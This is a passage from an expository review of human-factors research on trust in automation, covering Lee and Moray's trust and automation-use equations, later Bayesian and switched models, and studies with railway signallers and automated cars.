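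The equation also does not keep trust within the scale. With the published coefficients and no faults, trust settles at 0.114 times performance, so a plant that always runs at 100 would give a trust of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

The equation has the same weights for everyone and no term for a person's general attitude to machines. Suppose one operator's trust starts at 8 and another's at 4, and both then see the same plant do the same things. The difference shrinks to 2.3 points, then 1.3, and is about a quarter of a point after five trials. The equation therefore predicts that half an hour of shared experience should make them nearly alike. Lee and See, however, report large individual differences in trust, which they explain by a feedback loop. A slightly more trusting person switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly less trusting one stays in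 manual control and sees nothing that would change their mind.

The equation omits that loop because it has no term for which mode the operator is using. *P* measures the performance of the whole plant, so if an operator turns off a bad pump controller and runs the pump expertly by hand, both *P* and the calculated trust in the system go up. Some of that trust would be confidence in the operator's own skill.

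For similar reasons, trust in the equation always recovers fully once the fault is gone and performance is back to normal. A bad first hour has almost no effect on trust by the end of the second. The trust of Lee and Moray's operators did not recover fully. Lee and See also cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, which found that people trusted automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved.

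The data also limit what we can conclude from the fault coefficients. Each operator met two fault episodes, first a transient one and then a chronic one. Operators who had already seen a pump recover may have expected the second fault to pass too, which would have slowed their loss of trust. A single variable for fault size also leaves out the kind of fault. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports a small air traffic simulation by Masalonis and colleagues in which an aid that missed an impending conflict between aircraft lost more trust than one that gave a false alarm.

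### From six minutes to twelve seconds

Lee and Moray estimated the equation's coefficients from six-minute trials. This caused a problem when Raeth and Reising tried to adapt the equation for the cockpit. They wanted a computer to estimate how much a pilot trusted an automatic aid at each moment of a mission, and to take over work based on that estimate. Their simulated mission was a three-hour attack on a ground target, and the computer calculated trust every 12 seconds.

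With the original equation, a fault's remaining effect on trust halves in a little over seven minutes. If a computer applies the same coefficient of 0.570 every 12 seconds, the effect halves in 15 seconds. For the effect to fade at the original speed, the coefficient would have to be about 0.98, and the other coefficients would have to change as well. Raeth and Reising acknowledged that their results would be more accurate with the original interval.

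They did lengthen the memory in another way, by replacing the values from the previous trial with weighted averages over many past moments. For an experienced pilot, the weights declined evenly as events receded into the past, so old events still counted, while for an inexperienced pilot they declined steeply, so the present dominated. They also filled in the gaps between the fault codes and added a code of 5 for complete failure. Lee advised them to assign that code to a 45 per cent fault instead, which was closer to what his data could support.

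Their last addition was danger, which they defined as

danger = 100 × hazard × risk

where hazard is how likely the circumstances are to injure or kill someone, and risk is how likely the dangerous event is to happen. With a hazard of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5, danger is 45. Danger, past faults and poor past performance together set a ceiling on how far trust could recover. The ceiling gave them the incomplete recovery that the original equation lacks. It rested on a conjecture, which they thought experiments by Victor Riley partly supported.

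In the model of a mission with two five-minute failures, the experienced pilot's trust was 46 per cent of the maximum during the first failure and 45 during the second, while the inexperienced pilot's fell to 45 and then 42. With seven failures, trust ended at 19 per cent for the experienced pilot and 14 for the inexperienced one, who later regained trust faster. No pilots took part in these tests. The difference between the two modelled pilots follows from the weights that Raeth and Reising gave them, and they had not yet checked whether such small gaps were statistically meaningful. They also doubted the result for seven failures, because after that many in one mission a real pilot might reject the aid completely and never fully trust it again.

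### Do failures count for more than successes?

Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do the work by hand will quickly switch off an aid that fails but take longer to switch it back on. Many researchers have since described trust as hard to build and easy to lose. Yang and colleagues support this description by citing Lee and Moray, along with a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which trust declined sharply when one or two failures interrupted about twenty successes.

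Because those experiments contained so few failures, Yang and colleagues designed one with many. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to pick the picture in each pair that they had seen before. For each pair, they chose alone, received a recommendation from an image-recognition aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. The aid was correct 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. After each pair, they marked their trust on a line, which Yang and colleagues converted to a score from 0 to 100. Subtracting each score from the next gave 39 changes in trust per person.

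Failures changed trust more than successes did. The size of a change also depended on what else happened in the trial:

- A failure of the aid cost more trust when the person's final answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people judged the same advice more harshly when it ended badly.
- A success gained more trust when the person had chosen the wrong picture alone. A failure cost slightly more when the person had been right alone, though the evidence for this was only marginal. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect.

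Lee and Moray's equation can account for only the first of these findings. A bad outcome also lowers performance, which the equation includes, but the equation has no term for how well the operator would have done without the machine.

The greater effect of failures is hard to interpret because part of it is arithmetic. Suppose someone works with an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, and their trust stays around a steady level. In 40 trials the aid succeeds 32 times and fails 8 times. For trust to end where it began, the 8 falls must add up to as much as the 32 rises, so the average fall must be four times the average rise. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, it must be nine times the average rise. A linear equation that treats successes and failures alike gives exactly these ratios.

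A large fall in trust after a rare failure therefore does not prove that people weigh failures more heavily. An aid that was right half the time would be a fairer test, because trust would then fall and rise equally often. Another fairer test would compare how fast trust changes after a lasting improvement in the aid and after an equally large lasting decline. The incomplete recovery of trust that Lee and Moray found is better evidence of a real asymmetry, because their linear equation cannot reproduce it. However, trust may also recover incompletely because operators who stay in manual control after a fault don't see the automation working properly again.

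### Models for individual operators

Later models tried to describe one person instead of an average. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes one by Xu and Dudek, who treated each person's trust as a hidden variable. Their program estimated trust during the work from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour, so it did not need the person to answer a question after every trial. Lu and Sarter proposed inferring trust from eye movements, such as how long a person's gaze rests on one spot.

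The 2020 paper itself belongs to a line of work in which Yang and others modelled trust with a Beta distribution. This is a probability curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1, so an estimate of trust can never leave the scale. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine its shape, and its average is

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

In a simple model of this kind, each success adds a weight to *α*, the running total of good experiences, and each failure adds a weight to *β*, the running total of bad ones. For example, a person who starts with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2 has a trust of 0.80. With invented weights of 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, a success would raise that trust to 9/11, or 0.82, and a failure would instead lower it to 8/12, or 0.67.

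After long experience the totals are larger, so each new event changes trust less. With *α* = 40 and *β* = 10, trust is again 0.80, but a failure now lowers it only to 0.77. Yang and colleagues call this stabilization, meaning that the average person's trust settles down after repeated work with the same machine. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, the fiftieth fault has the same immediate effect as the first. The weights also determine the level at which trust settles. If the machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the invented weights give a long-run trust of 0.67, which is lower than the machine's record deserves.

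Bayesian inference can fit such a model to one person from only a few ratings. The calculation starts from the range of weights found in other people and adjusts the weights after each rating the new person gives. Yang and colleagues report that their Beta model predicts trust more accurately than existing models. A drawback of the simple version is that its totals do not depend on the order of events. A failure an hour ago counts as much as one a minute ago, whereas Lee and Moray had found that recent trials affect trust the most.

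People's trust also follows different patterns over time, and a single average curve would fit none of them well. Dekarske and colleagues describe studies that sorted participants by these patterns into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", and a driving study by Liu and colleagues that sorted participants into sceptical and confident groups.

In their own experiment, Dekarske and colleagues returned to an equation closer to Lee and Moray's. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for odd circles in 20-second trials, alongside a computer-controlled searcher that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the ones it found. Participants could learn from its colour how capable it was. Because people use rating scales differently, Dekarske and colleagues rescaled each person's trust ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They then compared an ordinary regression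 with a time-series model that combined the searcher's properties with a memory of earlier trials. The time-series model predicted the next rating moderately better overall. It also did better in the group for whom the searcher's capability changed from trial to trial, which suggests that memory helps most when capability keeps changing.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) replaces Lee and Moray's single linear equation with a switched linear model, a set of linear equations of which one applies at each step, depending on the mode the system is in. Each equation has its own coefficients for past trust and for performance, and these also differ between supervisors. For example, one equation might apply when the machine does badly and another when it does well. If the performance coefficient were 0.10 in the first and 0.03 in the second (invented numbers),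 trust would fall quickly and return slowly. The paper uses this structure rather than other nonlinear models because a reader can still interpret the coefficients.

But a model with more coefficients needs more data from each person. An operator who has seen a machine fail only twice, like those in Lee and Moray's experiment, provides very little data for estimating a separate equation for failure. In a well-run plant, an engineer would have the least data for that equation, even though it would be the most useful one.

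## Trust against self-confidence in the choice of manual control

Lee and Moray's 1992 equation calculates how much an operator trusts the plant after each trial, but trust alone did not explain when operators switched a pump to manual control. After analyzing what operators did when faults occurred, Lee and Moray suggested that the choice depends both on trust in the automatic controllers and on self-confidence, meaning operators' confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand. An operator who has lost trust in an automatic pump may leave it on because they expect to do even worse by hand, while another who trusts the pump fairly well may still switch to manual because they think they can do better.

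If operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, the same rating of trust can lead to opposite choices. An operator who rates their trust in an automatic pump at 6 out of 10 should leave it in automatic mode if they rate their confidence in their own manual control at 4, but take over if they rate that confidence at 8.

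### An equation for the use of automation

John Lee tested the proposal in his second thesis experiment, and he and Moray published the results in 1994 under the same title as the thesis. Operators ran the simulated pasteurizer with its three automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. According to Lewis and colleagues, the operators used the automation when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower.

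Lee and Moray then wrote an equation for the share of control that an operator gives to the automation. In the form that Raeth and Reising print, with shorter symbols, it is

*U*(*t*) = *φ* × *U*(*t*−1) + *A*₁ × [*T*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)] + *A*₂ × *B* + *A*₃ × *a*(*t*)

- *U*(*t*) is the percentage of automatic control on the present trial, and *U*(*t*−1) the percentage on the trial before.
- *T*(*t*) is trust and *S*(*t*) is self-confidence, both as percentages.
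- *B* is the individual bias, how far this operator accepts automation in general.
- *a*(*t*) is a random disturbance.
- *φ*, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are weights, which show how much each term matters.

Like the equation for trust, this one carries over part of the previous value. Here that value is what the operator did, and trust is one of the causes.

This equation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Part of that success may have little to do with trust or self-confidence, because people who rarely change modes are easy to predict. Suppose an operator spends 25 trials entirely in automatic mode and the next 25 entirely in manual. A forecast that each trial will be like the last is wrong only once, and it accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance without using any ratings. The test of the ratings is whether they help predict the few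 trials on which an operator changes modes.

The third experiment in John Lee's thesis provides better evidence. It repeated the second with different faults, and the time-series model again described how operators used the automation.

### Two operators and one fault

The following example uses invented weights. Each operator keeps half of the previous trial's use, each point of difference between trust and self-confidence adds half a point, and the bias term adds 25:

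*U*(*t*) = 0.5 × *U*(*t*−1) + 0.5 × [*T*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)] + 25

With these weights, an operator whose trust in the pump equals their self-confidence settles at 50 per cent automatic control. A beginner has a self-confidence of 40 and an expert has one of 70. Both start with a trust of 80 in the same pump and have settled into a routine. The pump fails only on the second trial, and both operators' trust drops to 50 and then recovers.

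| Trial | Trust (both) | Beginner: trust minus self-confidence | Beginner: automatic control (%) | Expert: trust minus self-confidence | Expert: automatic control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | +40 | 90.0 | +10 | 60.0 |
| 2 (fault) | 50 | +10 | 75.0 | −20 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 60 | +20 | 72.5 | −10 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 70 | +30 | 76.3 | 0 | 46.3 |
| 5 | 80 | +40 | 83.1 | +10 | 53.1 |
| 6 | 80 | +40 | 86.6 | +10 | 56.6 |

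Trust is lowest on the second trial, but use of automatic control is lowest on the third. By the sixth trial, trust has been back at its earlier level for two trials, but use of automatic control has still not recovered.

Both operators reduce their use of the automation by the same amount, because the equation is linear. If each operator instead chose whichever controller they had more confidence in, the same fault and the same loss of trust would affect them differently. The beginner would stay in automatic mode throughout, because their trust never falls below their self-confidence, while the expert would switch to manual on the second and third trials. Lee and Moray also described the relation with logit curves, which are S-shaped. These curves are steep where trust and self-confidence are about equal and flat at the ends, so they come closer to an all-or-nothing choice and can never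 predict a share below 0 or above 100 per cent.

Whether an expert is right to take over depends on how skilled the expert is. Lee and Moray therefore extended Muir's advice on calibration to self-confidence. They wanted designers to help operators match their confidence to their own skill, as well as their trust to the machine's capabilities. Bainbridge's former experts are an obvious concern, because they may still rate their manual skill as highly as they did before it decayed.

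### Inertia and individual bias

The first term in the equation represents inertia, the tendency to stay in the current mode. Switching takes some effort and attention, and an operator who has just taken over has to learn how the pump responds to manual control before benefiting from the change. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later expressed this inertia as a threshold that the difference between trust and self-confidence must cross before the operator changes modes.

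Bias is easy to confuse with inertia. Someone who dislikes automation and runs every trial by hand has an automation use of 0 on each trial, so the previous trial predicts the next one perfectly, even though this person simply has no wish to switch. Unless the equation accounts for each operator's bias, stable preferences will be mistaken for inertia.

A bias term that differs for each person can also hide gaps in a model, because it absorbs whatever the other terms fail to explain. In Lee's third experiment, however, the biases he calculated from operators' behaviour corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so the biases seem to measure something real about the person.

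Raeth and Reising used the equation in their model of the fighter pilot, to decide how much work the computer should take over. They chose the weights themselves:

| | Previous use | Trust minus self-confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pilot | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Inexperienced pilot | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

They left out the random term and gave both pilots a neutral bias of 50. In the simulated mission with two failures, the experienced pilot left 29 per cent of the work to the automation during the first failure and 14 per cent during the second. The inexperienced pilot, who was less confident of coping alone, left 41 per cent and then 34 per cent.

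With these weights, if trust and self-confidence are equal, the experienced pilot settles at less than 6 per cent automatic control and the inexperienced one at 32 per cent, although both have a supposedly neutral attitude. If the experienced pilot's trust stays 30 points below self-confidence, the equation gives minus 21 per cent, which a program would have to treat as zero. These odd results come from requiring the weights to add up to 1. That works for an average of ordinary percentages, but the difference between trust and self-confidence can be negative. Raeth and Reising also suggested weighting trust and self-confidence separately, since the two may not balance each other exactly.

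### Faults in manual control

If an operator's self-confidence never changes, subtracting it from trust does not help predict when that operator will switch, because the difference rises and falls exactly as trust does and has the same correlation with use. Self-confidence can still help explain why one operator uses more automation than another. To find out whether it also affects when a person switches, an experimenter has to change it, and the simplest way is to introduce faults into manual control.

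Gao and Lee describe an experiment that did this on a simulated plant for pasteurizing orange juice. Twenty-four people ran the plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. The first day was for training, and each of the other two days had six trials without faults, then ten in which either automatic or manual control was faulty. The fault grew from trial to trial. Half of the operators had the automatic faults first, and the other half had the manual faults first. One group also heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while the other heard noise unrelated to it.

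As the automatic faults grew, more operators switched to manual control. Each operator generally spent a whole trial in either automatic or manual mode, so the gradual decline in the group's average time in automatic mode came from individuals switching completely at different points. Operators with the informative sound showed less inertia, which suggests that some apparent reluctance to switch is slowness in noticing that something has changed.

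In the group that heard the sound and met the manual faults first, self-confidence fell only slightly when manual control failed and rose much more when the operators used manual control. Practice with manual control therefore seems to build the self-confidence that leads operators to choose it. An operator who switches to manual after an automatic fault gains self-confidence, and would then need more trust in the repaired automatic controller than before to switch back.

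The experiment's design favoured automation in one respect, because every trial began in automatic mode. All operators could see how the automatic controller performed, but they could judge their own control only by choosing it. An operator who gave up on manual control during the faulty trials would not have learned that it was working again. Gao and Lee found a general preference for automatic control in the data, and the starting mode may have contributed to it.

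### A human partner, a route planner and a heating plant

Trust minus self-confidence might describe any decision to hand over work, whether to a machine or to a colleague. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared handing work to an automatic controller with handing it to a supposed human partner. In the first of its process-control experiments, the relation between trust and handing over work had the same form for both, but was weaker for the partner. According to Lewis and colleagues, the difference between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance on the automation. Faults in the automation did not lower people's self-confidence, so the ratings of trust and self-confidence were at least partly separate.

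The second experiment also found that people kept a task for themselves more often when they thought their human partner considered them trustworthy, and gave it away more often when they thought the partner had a low opinion of them. This had no effect on how they worked with the automatic controller. A person may hold on to a job to live up to a colleague's good opinion, or give it up because the colleague seems to doubt them, but a pump controller has no opinion of its operator. The simple difference between trust and self-confidence may therefore describe work with machines better than work with people, even though the idea began with trust between people.

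Peter de Vries, Cees Midden and Don Bouwhuis (2003) had participants plan routes on a computer, either by hand or with an automatic planner, and varied how often each method failed. Frequent errors by the planner lowered trust in it, and frequent errors in manual mode lowered self-confidence, though to a lesser extent. In the last trials participants chose the method themselves, and the difference between their ratings of trust and self-confidence strongly predicted how often they chose the automatic planner.

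This is good evidence for the model because errors in each mode lowered the attitude that the model connects with that mode, even though the task has little in common with running a dairy. De Vries and colleagues also found signs of a basic tendency to trust one's own abilities over the system's, whereas the bias in the juice plant favored the system. A preference for oneself is evidently not fixed in human nature, and a designer can't carry the bias term from one task to another.

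The model did worse in an experiment by Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh (2000), in which operators ran a simulated central heating plant and dealt with leaks under time pressure. Lewis and colleagues report that the experiment did not reproduce Lee and Moray's results. The automation's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. Trust depended on properties of the system, such as real or apparent false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operators' own traits and experiences, such as whether they had been responsible for an accident.

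Lewis and colleagues point to the level of automation as a possible reason. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, reprinted in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 3 the computer narrows the possible actions to a few, and at level 7 it acts automatically and then tells the person. Results that held at level 3 did not recur at level 7.

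At the higher level, the model has much less to predict. Lee and Moray's operators could decide at leisure who should control the pump. If a computer shuts down a leaking plant before anyone has chosen anything, the operator's trust may affect how they feel about the shutdown but not whether it happens. Inagaki uses the term "trading of control" for passing responsibility for a task back and forth between person and computer, and stresses that someone has to decide when it passes. Lee and Moray's equation covers the case where the operator decides.

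Trust still matters at the higher levels of automation, because an operator who cannot stop the computer from acting in the moment may still refuse to work with it later. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that changes its own level and can make decisions itself when time is short. They considered such automation necessary for safety but did not assume that people would accept it, so they analysed people's ratings of trust.

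### Workload, risk and fatigue

Riley argued that workload and risk can outweigh trust. If so, an overloaded or tired person may hand a task to a machine they don't especially trust, and a person who faces serious consequences may refuse to use a machine they do trust. Parasuraman and Riley concluded in a 1997 review that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

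The choice of manual control may have little to do with trust. In an example of Inagaki's, the pilots have prepared an automatic landing from the south when the controller tells them that strong winds require an approach from the north. The northern approach crosses mountains, and that runway lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. They may trust the autopilot as much as before and feel less confident about the manual landing than they would like. The equation would predict more automatic control, but they use none.

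In Riley's 1994 experiments, people were free to choose whether to use automation. Raeth and Reising report that people relied on the automation less when errors could have severe consequences and it had already proved unreliable. Risk did not affect trust until after the second failure. The first failure did not lower trust, whereas in Lee and Moray's plant trust fell sharply on the first faulty trial. Lewis and colleagues add that once trust had dropped, people took longer to turn the automation back on when the risk was high. But faults did not necessarily reduce trust if people knew about them in advance, perhaps because a known fault is less of a risk.

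These findings fit poorly with how Raeth and Reising treated self-confidence. They set it at 100 minus the danger, so a pilot in great danger would lose self-confidence and hand over more work to the computer. Riley's participants, however, became more reluctant to use unreliable automation as the stakes rose. Both reactions are plausible, because danger may make pilots doubt both the computer and themselves. Which doubt is greater will depend on what has just gone wrong.

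Experience raises a similar difficulty for the model. Experienced pilots should be more confident in their flying, so under the model they should use less automation, other things being equal. Raeth and Reising cite Riley's work as partial support for the view that experienced pilots use automation more than inexperienced ones, even when it fails. In their own simulation, however, the experienced pilot took over more of the work during failures than the inexperienced one did. Experienced pilots may have learned how quickly work builds up later in a mission and keep the automation on to leave time for it, a reason that ratings of trust and self-confidence don't capture.

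Lee and See respond to such findings by arguing that trust guides use but does not determine it. A tired operator who hands a task to the automation despite low trust shows only that something else mattered more on that occasion, not that trust is unimportant. They warn that researchers who define trust as the intention to rely on automation, or as the act of relying on it, will confuse the effects of trust with those of workload.

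The reply is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because whenever trust fails to predict what people do, a defender can point to workload or fatigue. To test the claim, experimenters have to measure these other influences in the same people and see how much of their behavior trust still explains.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, did this for workload in three experiments:

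1. Participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, in an easier and a harder version. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The harder version did not increase use, but it did not reduce self-confidence either.
2. Participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Use differed between the easiest and the hardest level, and was again related to trust and self-confidence.
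3. Participants did the same ship task and also rated how hard it felt. Both their perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced how much they used the automation.

The first result leaves room to reconcile the two sides, because difficulty might increase the use of automation mainly by making people doubt that they can manage alone, and in the warehouse it did not create that doubt. If difficulty worked only in this way, trust and self-confidence would already account for the effect of workload. The third experiment suggests that they don't account for all of it, since how hard the task felt also mattered.

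Patton also reviewed earlier studies that measured both trust and use, and found that the two are not strongly correlated. Researchers should therefore not treat one as a measure of the other, though several have. This is consistent with Lee and Moray, who argued from the start that trust predicts use poorly unless self-confidence is also taken into account.

Workload and risk can also change trust itself. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 126 people received conflicting advice from an automated aid and a human one about the safest route for a convoy. Trust in the automated aid fell as workload increased, and trust in the human aid rose with perceived risk. An overloaded operator may therefore need the automation more while trusting it less. Lyons and Stokes (2012) had found that people relied less on a human aid when the risk was higher.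 The two results conflict unless people can trust an adviser more and still follow the advice less, and they leave the effect of risk on the choice between person and machine unsettled.

### What the difference leaves out

The model is best at predicting whether people will use automation more or less. In pasteurizers, route planning, warehouses and ship detection, people used automation more when their trust in it was higher relative to their self-confidence. The model is less good at predicting how much a particular person will use automation, because that depends on the person's bias and on how strongly they react when the difference between trust and self-confidence changes.

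Subtracting one rating from the other also discards information. An operator with a trust of 90 and a self-confidence of 85 has the same difference as one with 25 and 20. The second expects trouble with both automatic and manual control, and may hesitate, check the plant constantly or call for help, while the first has little to worry about. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the two attitudes as separate states. It uses data from 340 participants to model how trust, self-confidence and reliance are related in each combination of high and low trust and self-confidence, so the model can distinguish between these two operators.

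Self-confidence ratings can also be misleading. Operators are asked how well they can control the pump by hand, but someone who dislikes computers may give a high rating to justify having already chosen manual control. The rating would then be a result of the choice rather than an explanation for it. The study by De Vries and colleagues, which controlled how often each mode failed and recorded the choices afterwards, is less vulnerable to this objection than studies that only correlate ratings with behaviour.

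An engineer cannot calculate a new operator's bias because there is no record of past use. In Lee's third experiment, bias matched general attitudes, which suggests that a questionnaire before the first shift could provide a rough value. The questionnaire would not measure how the operator responds to a change in trust, and for some people this cannot be learned from behaviour either. Some operators in Jieun Lee's repetitions never changed modes, so their choices showed which mode they preferred but not how far their trust would have had to move before they switched.

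## Tests on railways, in cars and with AI systems

Most of the people who rated their trust in the simulated dairies were students who had known the plant for a few hours or days, and their mistakes did not affect real production. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 railway signallers at work in four British signalling centres to find out whether the laboratory findings about trust and use also hold for people who may supervise the same automation for years and whose mistakes delay trains.

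### Signallers and automatic route setting

A signaller sets the path of each train through the network, in the right order and at the right time. In these centres, Automated Route Setting does most of this from the timetable and works out which train should go first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers must judge from experience when to step in. They can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. They rarely switch it off but often step in briefly, and Balfe and colleagues counted these interventions as disuse.

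The researchers chose two workstations in each centre and observed three 90-minute sessions at each, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that signallers at the same workstation faced almost the same traffic. The 24 sessions covered 21 signallers, because three happened to be on duty twice. All were men with at least five years' experience of the system. The observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds, over a thousand times per session.

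| Activity | What counted | Average share of time (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48 | 16–73 |
| Quiet time | Chatting, reading, making tea | 22 | 4–66 |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11 | 3–23 |
| Intervening | Setting routes or typing commands to the system | 9 | 1–19 |
| Communicating | Calls and talk about the current traffic | 8 | 0–21 |

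In one centre, signallers also operated level crossings with cameras, which had a separate code.

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One was "I trust ARS", the system's initials. The others covered reliability, robustness, understanding, competence, feedback, dependability, liking for the system, predictability and faith. The researchers compared signallers at the same workstation and sorted them into high, medium and low groups for each activity. They excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with serious disruption, which left 19 men. Eight of them intervened little and five intervened a lot.

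The men who intervened little agreed more strongly that they trusted the system, could rely on it to function as it should, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also had more faith that it would handle situations even when they had no reason to expect it to. The men who intervened a lot were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups also differed on whether the system gives explicit information about its planned actions. It gives none about its next route, so the men who agreed may have learned to work out its plans from its behaviour.

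This supports the laboratory finding that people who trust automation less take over from it more. Other results differed from those of Muir and Moray's dairy study, which found that trust depended mainly on competence and that operators monitored trusted automation less. Ratings of competence did not differ between signallers who intervened more and those who intervened less, and no rating differed between those who monitored more and those who monitored less. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in such systems may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation.

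The evidence for such a large difference is weak. All the signallers agreed that the system performs well when trains run normally, so this rating could not distinguish the two groups, even if competence was essential to their trust. In addition, Muir and Moray examined which ratings rose and fell with overall trust, whereas the rail study examined which ratings differed between people who behaved differently.

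The results also depended too much on the wording of single statements. The groups differed on "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to" but not on "I can count on ARS to do its job", which means almost the same. Comparing 19 statements for three activities takes 57 tests, and about three of these would be significant by chance. The researchers found nine, seven of them for intervention, so the link with intervention is probably real even if the exact list of statements is unreliable. One man was observed at the same workstation on two days when it was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single session is only a rough guide to how much a signaller usually intervenes.

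The signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral, but only one of them chose not to use it during a session. Most thought it less competent than themselves, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well under disruption, but it was still useful in normal conditions. This partial reliance would not show up in laboratory studies that offer only automatic or manual control.

### Takeover requests and malfunctions in cars

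An automated car may stop driving itself for two reasons. It may reach a system limit, where it meets conditions it was not designed for, such as the end of a motorway, and signals the driver to take over. It may also malfunction, which means it fails under conditions it should be able to handle.

In 2019, psychologists at Ulm University in Germany reported two simulator experiments that measured trust before, during and after such events, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while their car drove along a motorway and overtook slower traffic by itself. Everyone received a takeover request early in the drive and another near the end. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them and stopped at the roadside. The second experiment had 47 people and no takeover requests. The researchers told about half beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such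 as the side of a lorry, could disrupt the sensors and cause an emergency stop, and let them practise such a stop.

At the University of Tsukuba, Jieun Lee studied 56 drivers aged 19 to 75 in a less automated car that they had to supervise all the time. They made four simulated drives and rated their trust after each on a line from 0 to 100. On a curve in the third drive, the system announced that it was giving up control and did so five seconds later. The cause was either a system limit, when fog suddenly appeared, or a malfunction with no visible change, and each happened to half of the drivers. Half of each group had learned in advance what the warning would look like and what could cause it, while the rest knew only that they might have to take over.

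The table gives average trust at three moments. Some of the averages combine groups that the researchers reported separately.

| Event | Drivers | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm: first takeover request | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Ulm: malfunction, first experiment | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Ulm: second takeover request | 31 | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Ulm: malfunction, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
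| Ulm: malfunction, explained beforehand | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Tsukuba: system gives up control (0–100) | 56 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 67.8 |

Lee and Moray had also seen trust drop and then recover in their plant, but the drivers' trust recovered more fully. In Ulm, it had returned by the next rating after a malfunction, and by the end of the drive it did not differ significantly between people who had experienced a malfunction and people who had not. One likely reason is that the car soon drove itself again, so drivers could see it working, unlike plant operators who stayed in manual control. Another is that each driver had only one malfunction, and it was mild.

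In Ulm, trust did not recover after the second takeover request. Repeated requests may do more lasting harm to trust, but the last rating came soon after the second request and was part of a longer questionnaire. The researchers suspected that a longer questionnaire had made people more critical at another point in the drive, and the same could have happened here.

Explaining the malfunction beforehand almost removed the drop in trust and did not make people trust the car less at the start. The informed drivers had also practised the emergency stop, which may account for part of the effect. In the first experiment, however, everyone had practised a malfunction without learning its cause, and trust still fell by 0.63. These results support Muir's advice to teach users a machine's limits, but only modestly, since the two groups had 11 and 12 people and no test directly compared their drops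 in trust.

At Tsukuba, the drop was small and the evidence for it is mixed. Lee's comparison of the second and third drives, corrected for the many comparisons made, was far from significant (*p* = 0.77). That test seems too strict. The averages and spreads reported for the four groups imply that comparing each driver's own two ratings would give a *t* of about 3, which suggests a small but real drop. The rise on the fourth drive was significant even in the stricter test. Every group experienced a failure, so some of that rise may have come from growing experience with the car.

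Drivers also reacted in opposite ways, which the average does not show. Lee counted 36 drivers whose trust fell after the system gave up control, and trust recovered in 32 of them. The other 20 trusted the car more afterwards. They may have been reassured that it warned them in time and that they could take over safely.

Trust fell by about 3.6 points after either a malfunction or a system limit, then rose by 8.1 points after a malfunction and 4.4 after a limit, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee had expected trust to recover only after a limit. The two failures may have felt similar to the drivers because both came with five seconds' notice. Trust fell by an average of 2.1 points among drivers given detailed information and 5.1 among the others. This difference was in the same direction as the Ulm result, but Lee found no significant effect of information.

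The thesis also reports that dependability best predicted these drivers' initial trust, as it had in the rebuilt dairy. However, the printed questions for dependability and faith are identical. This may be only a mistake in the table, but it makes a comparison of the two hard to judge.

### Errors by AI assistants

A pump or a car shows at least some of its errors in what it physically does, but a conversational AI assistant may give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how this affects people's reliance on such an assistant.

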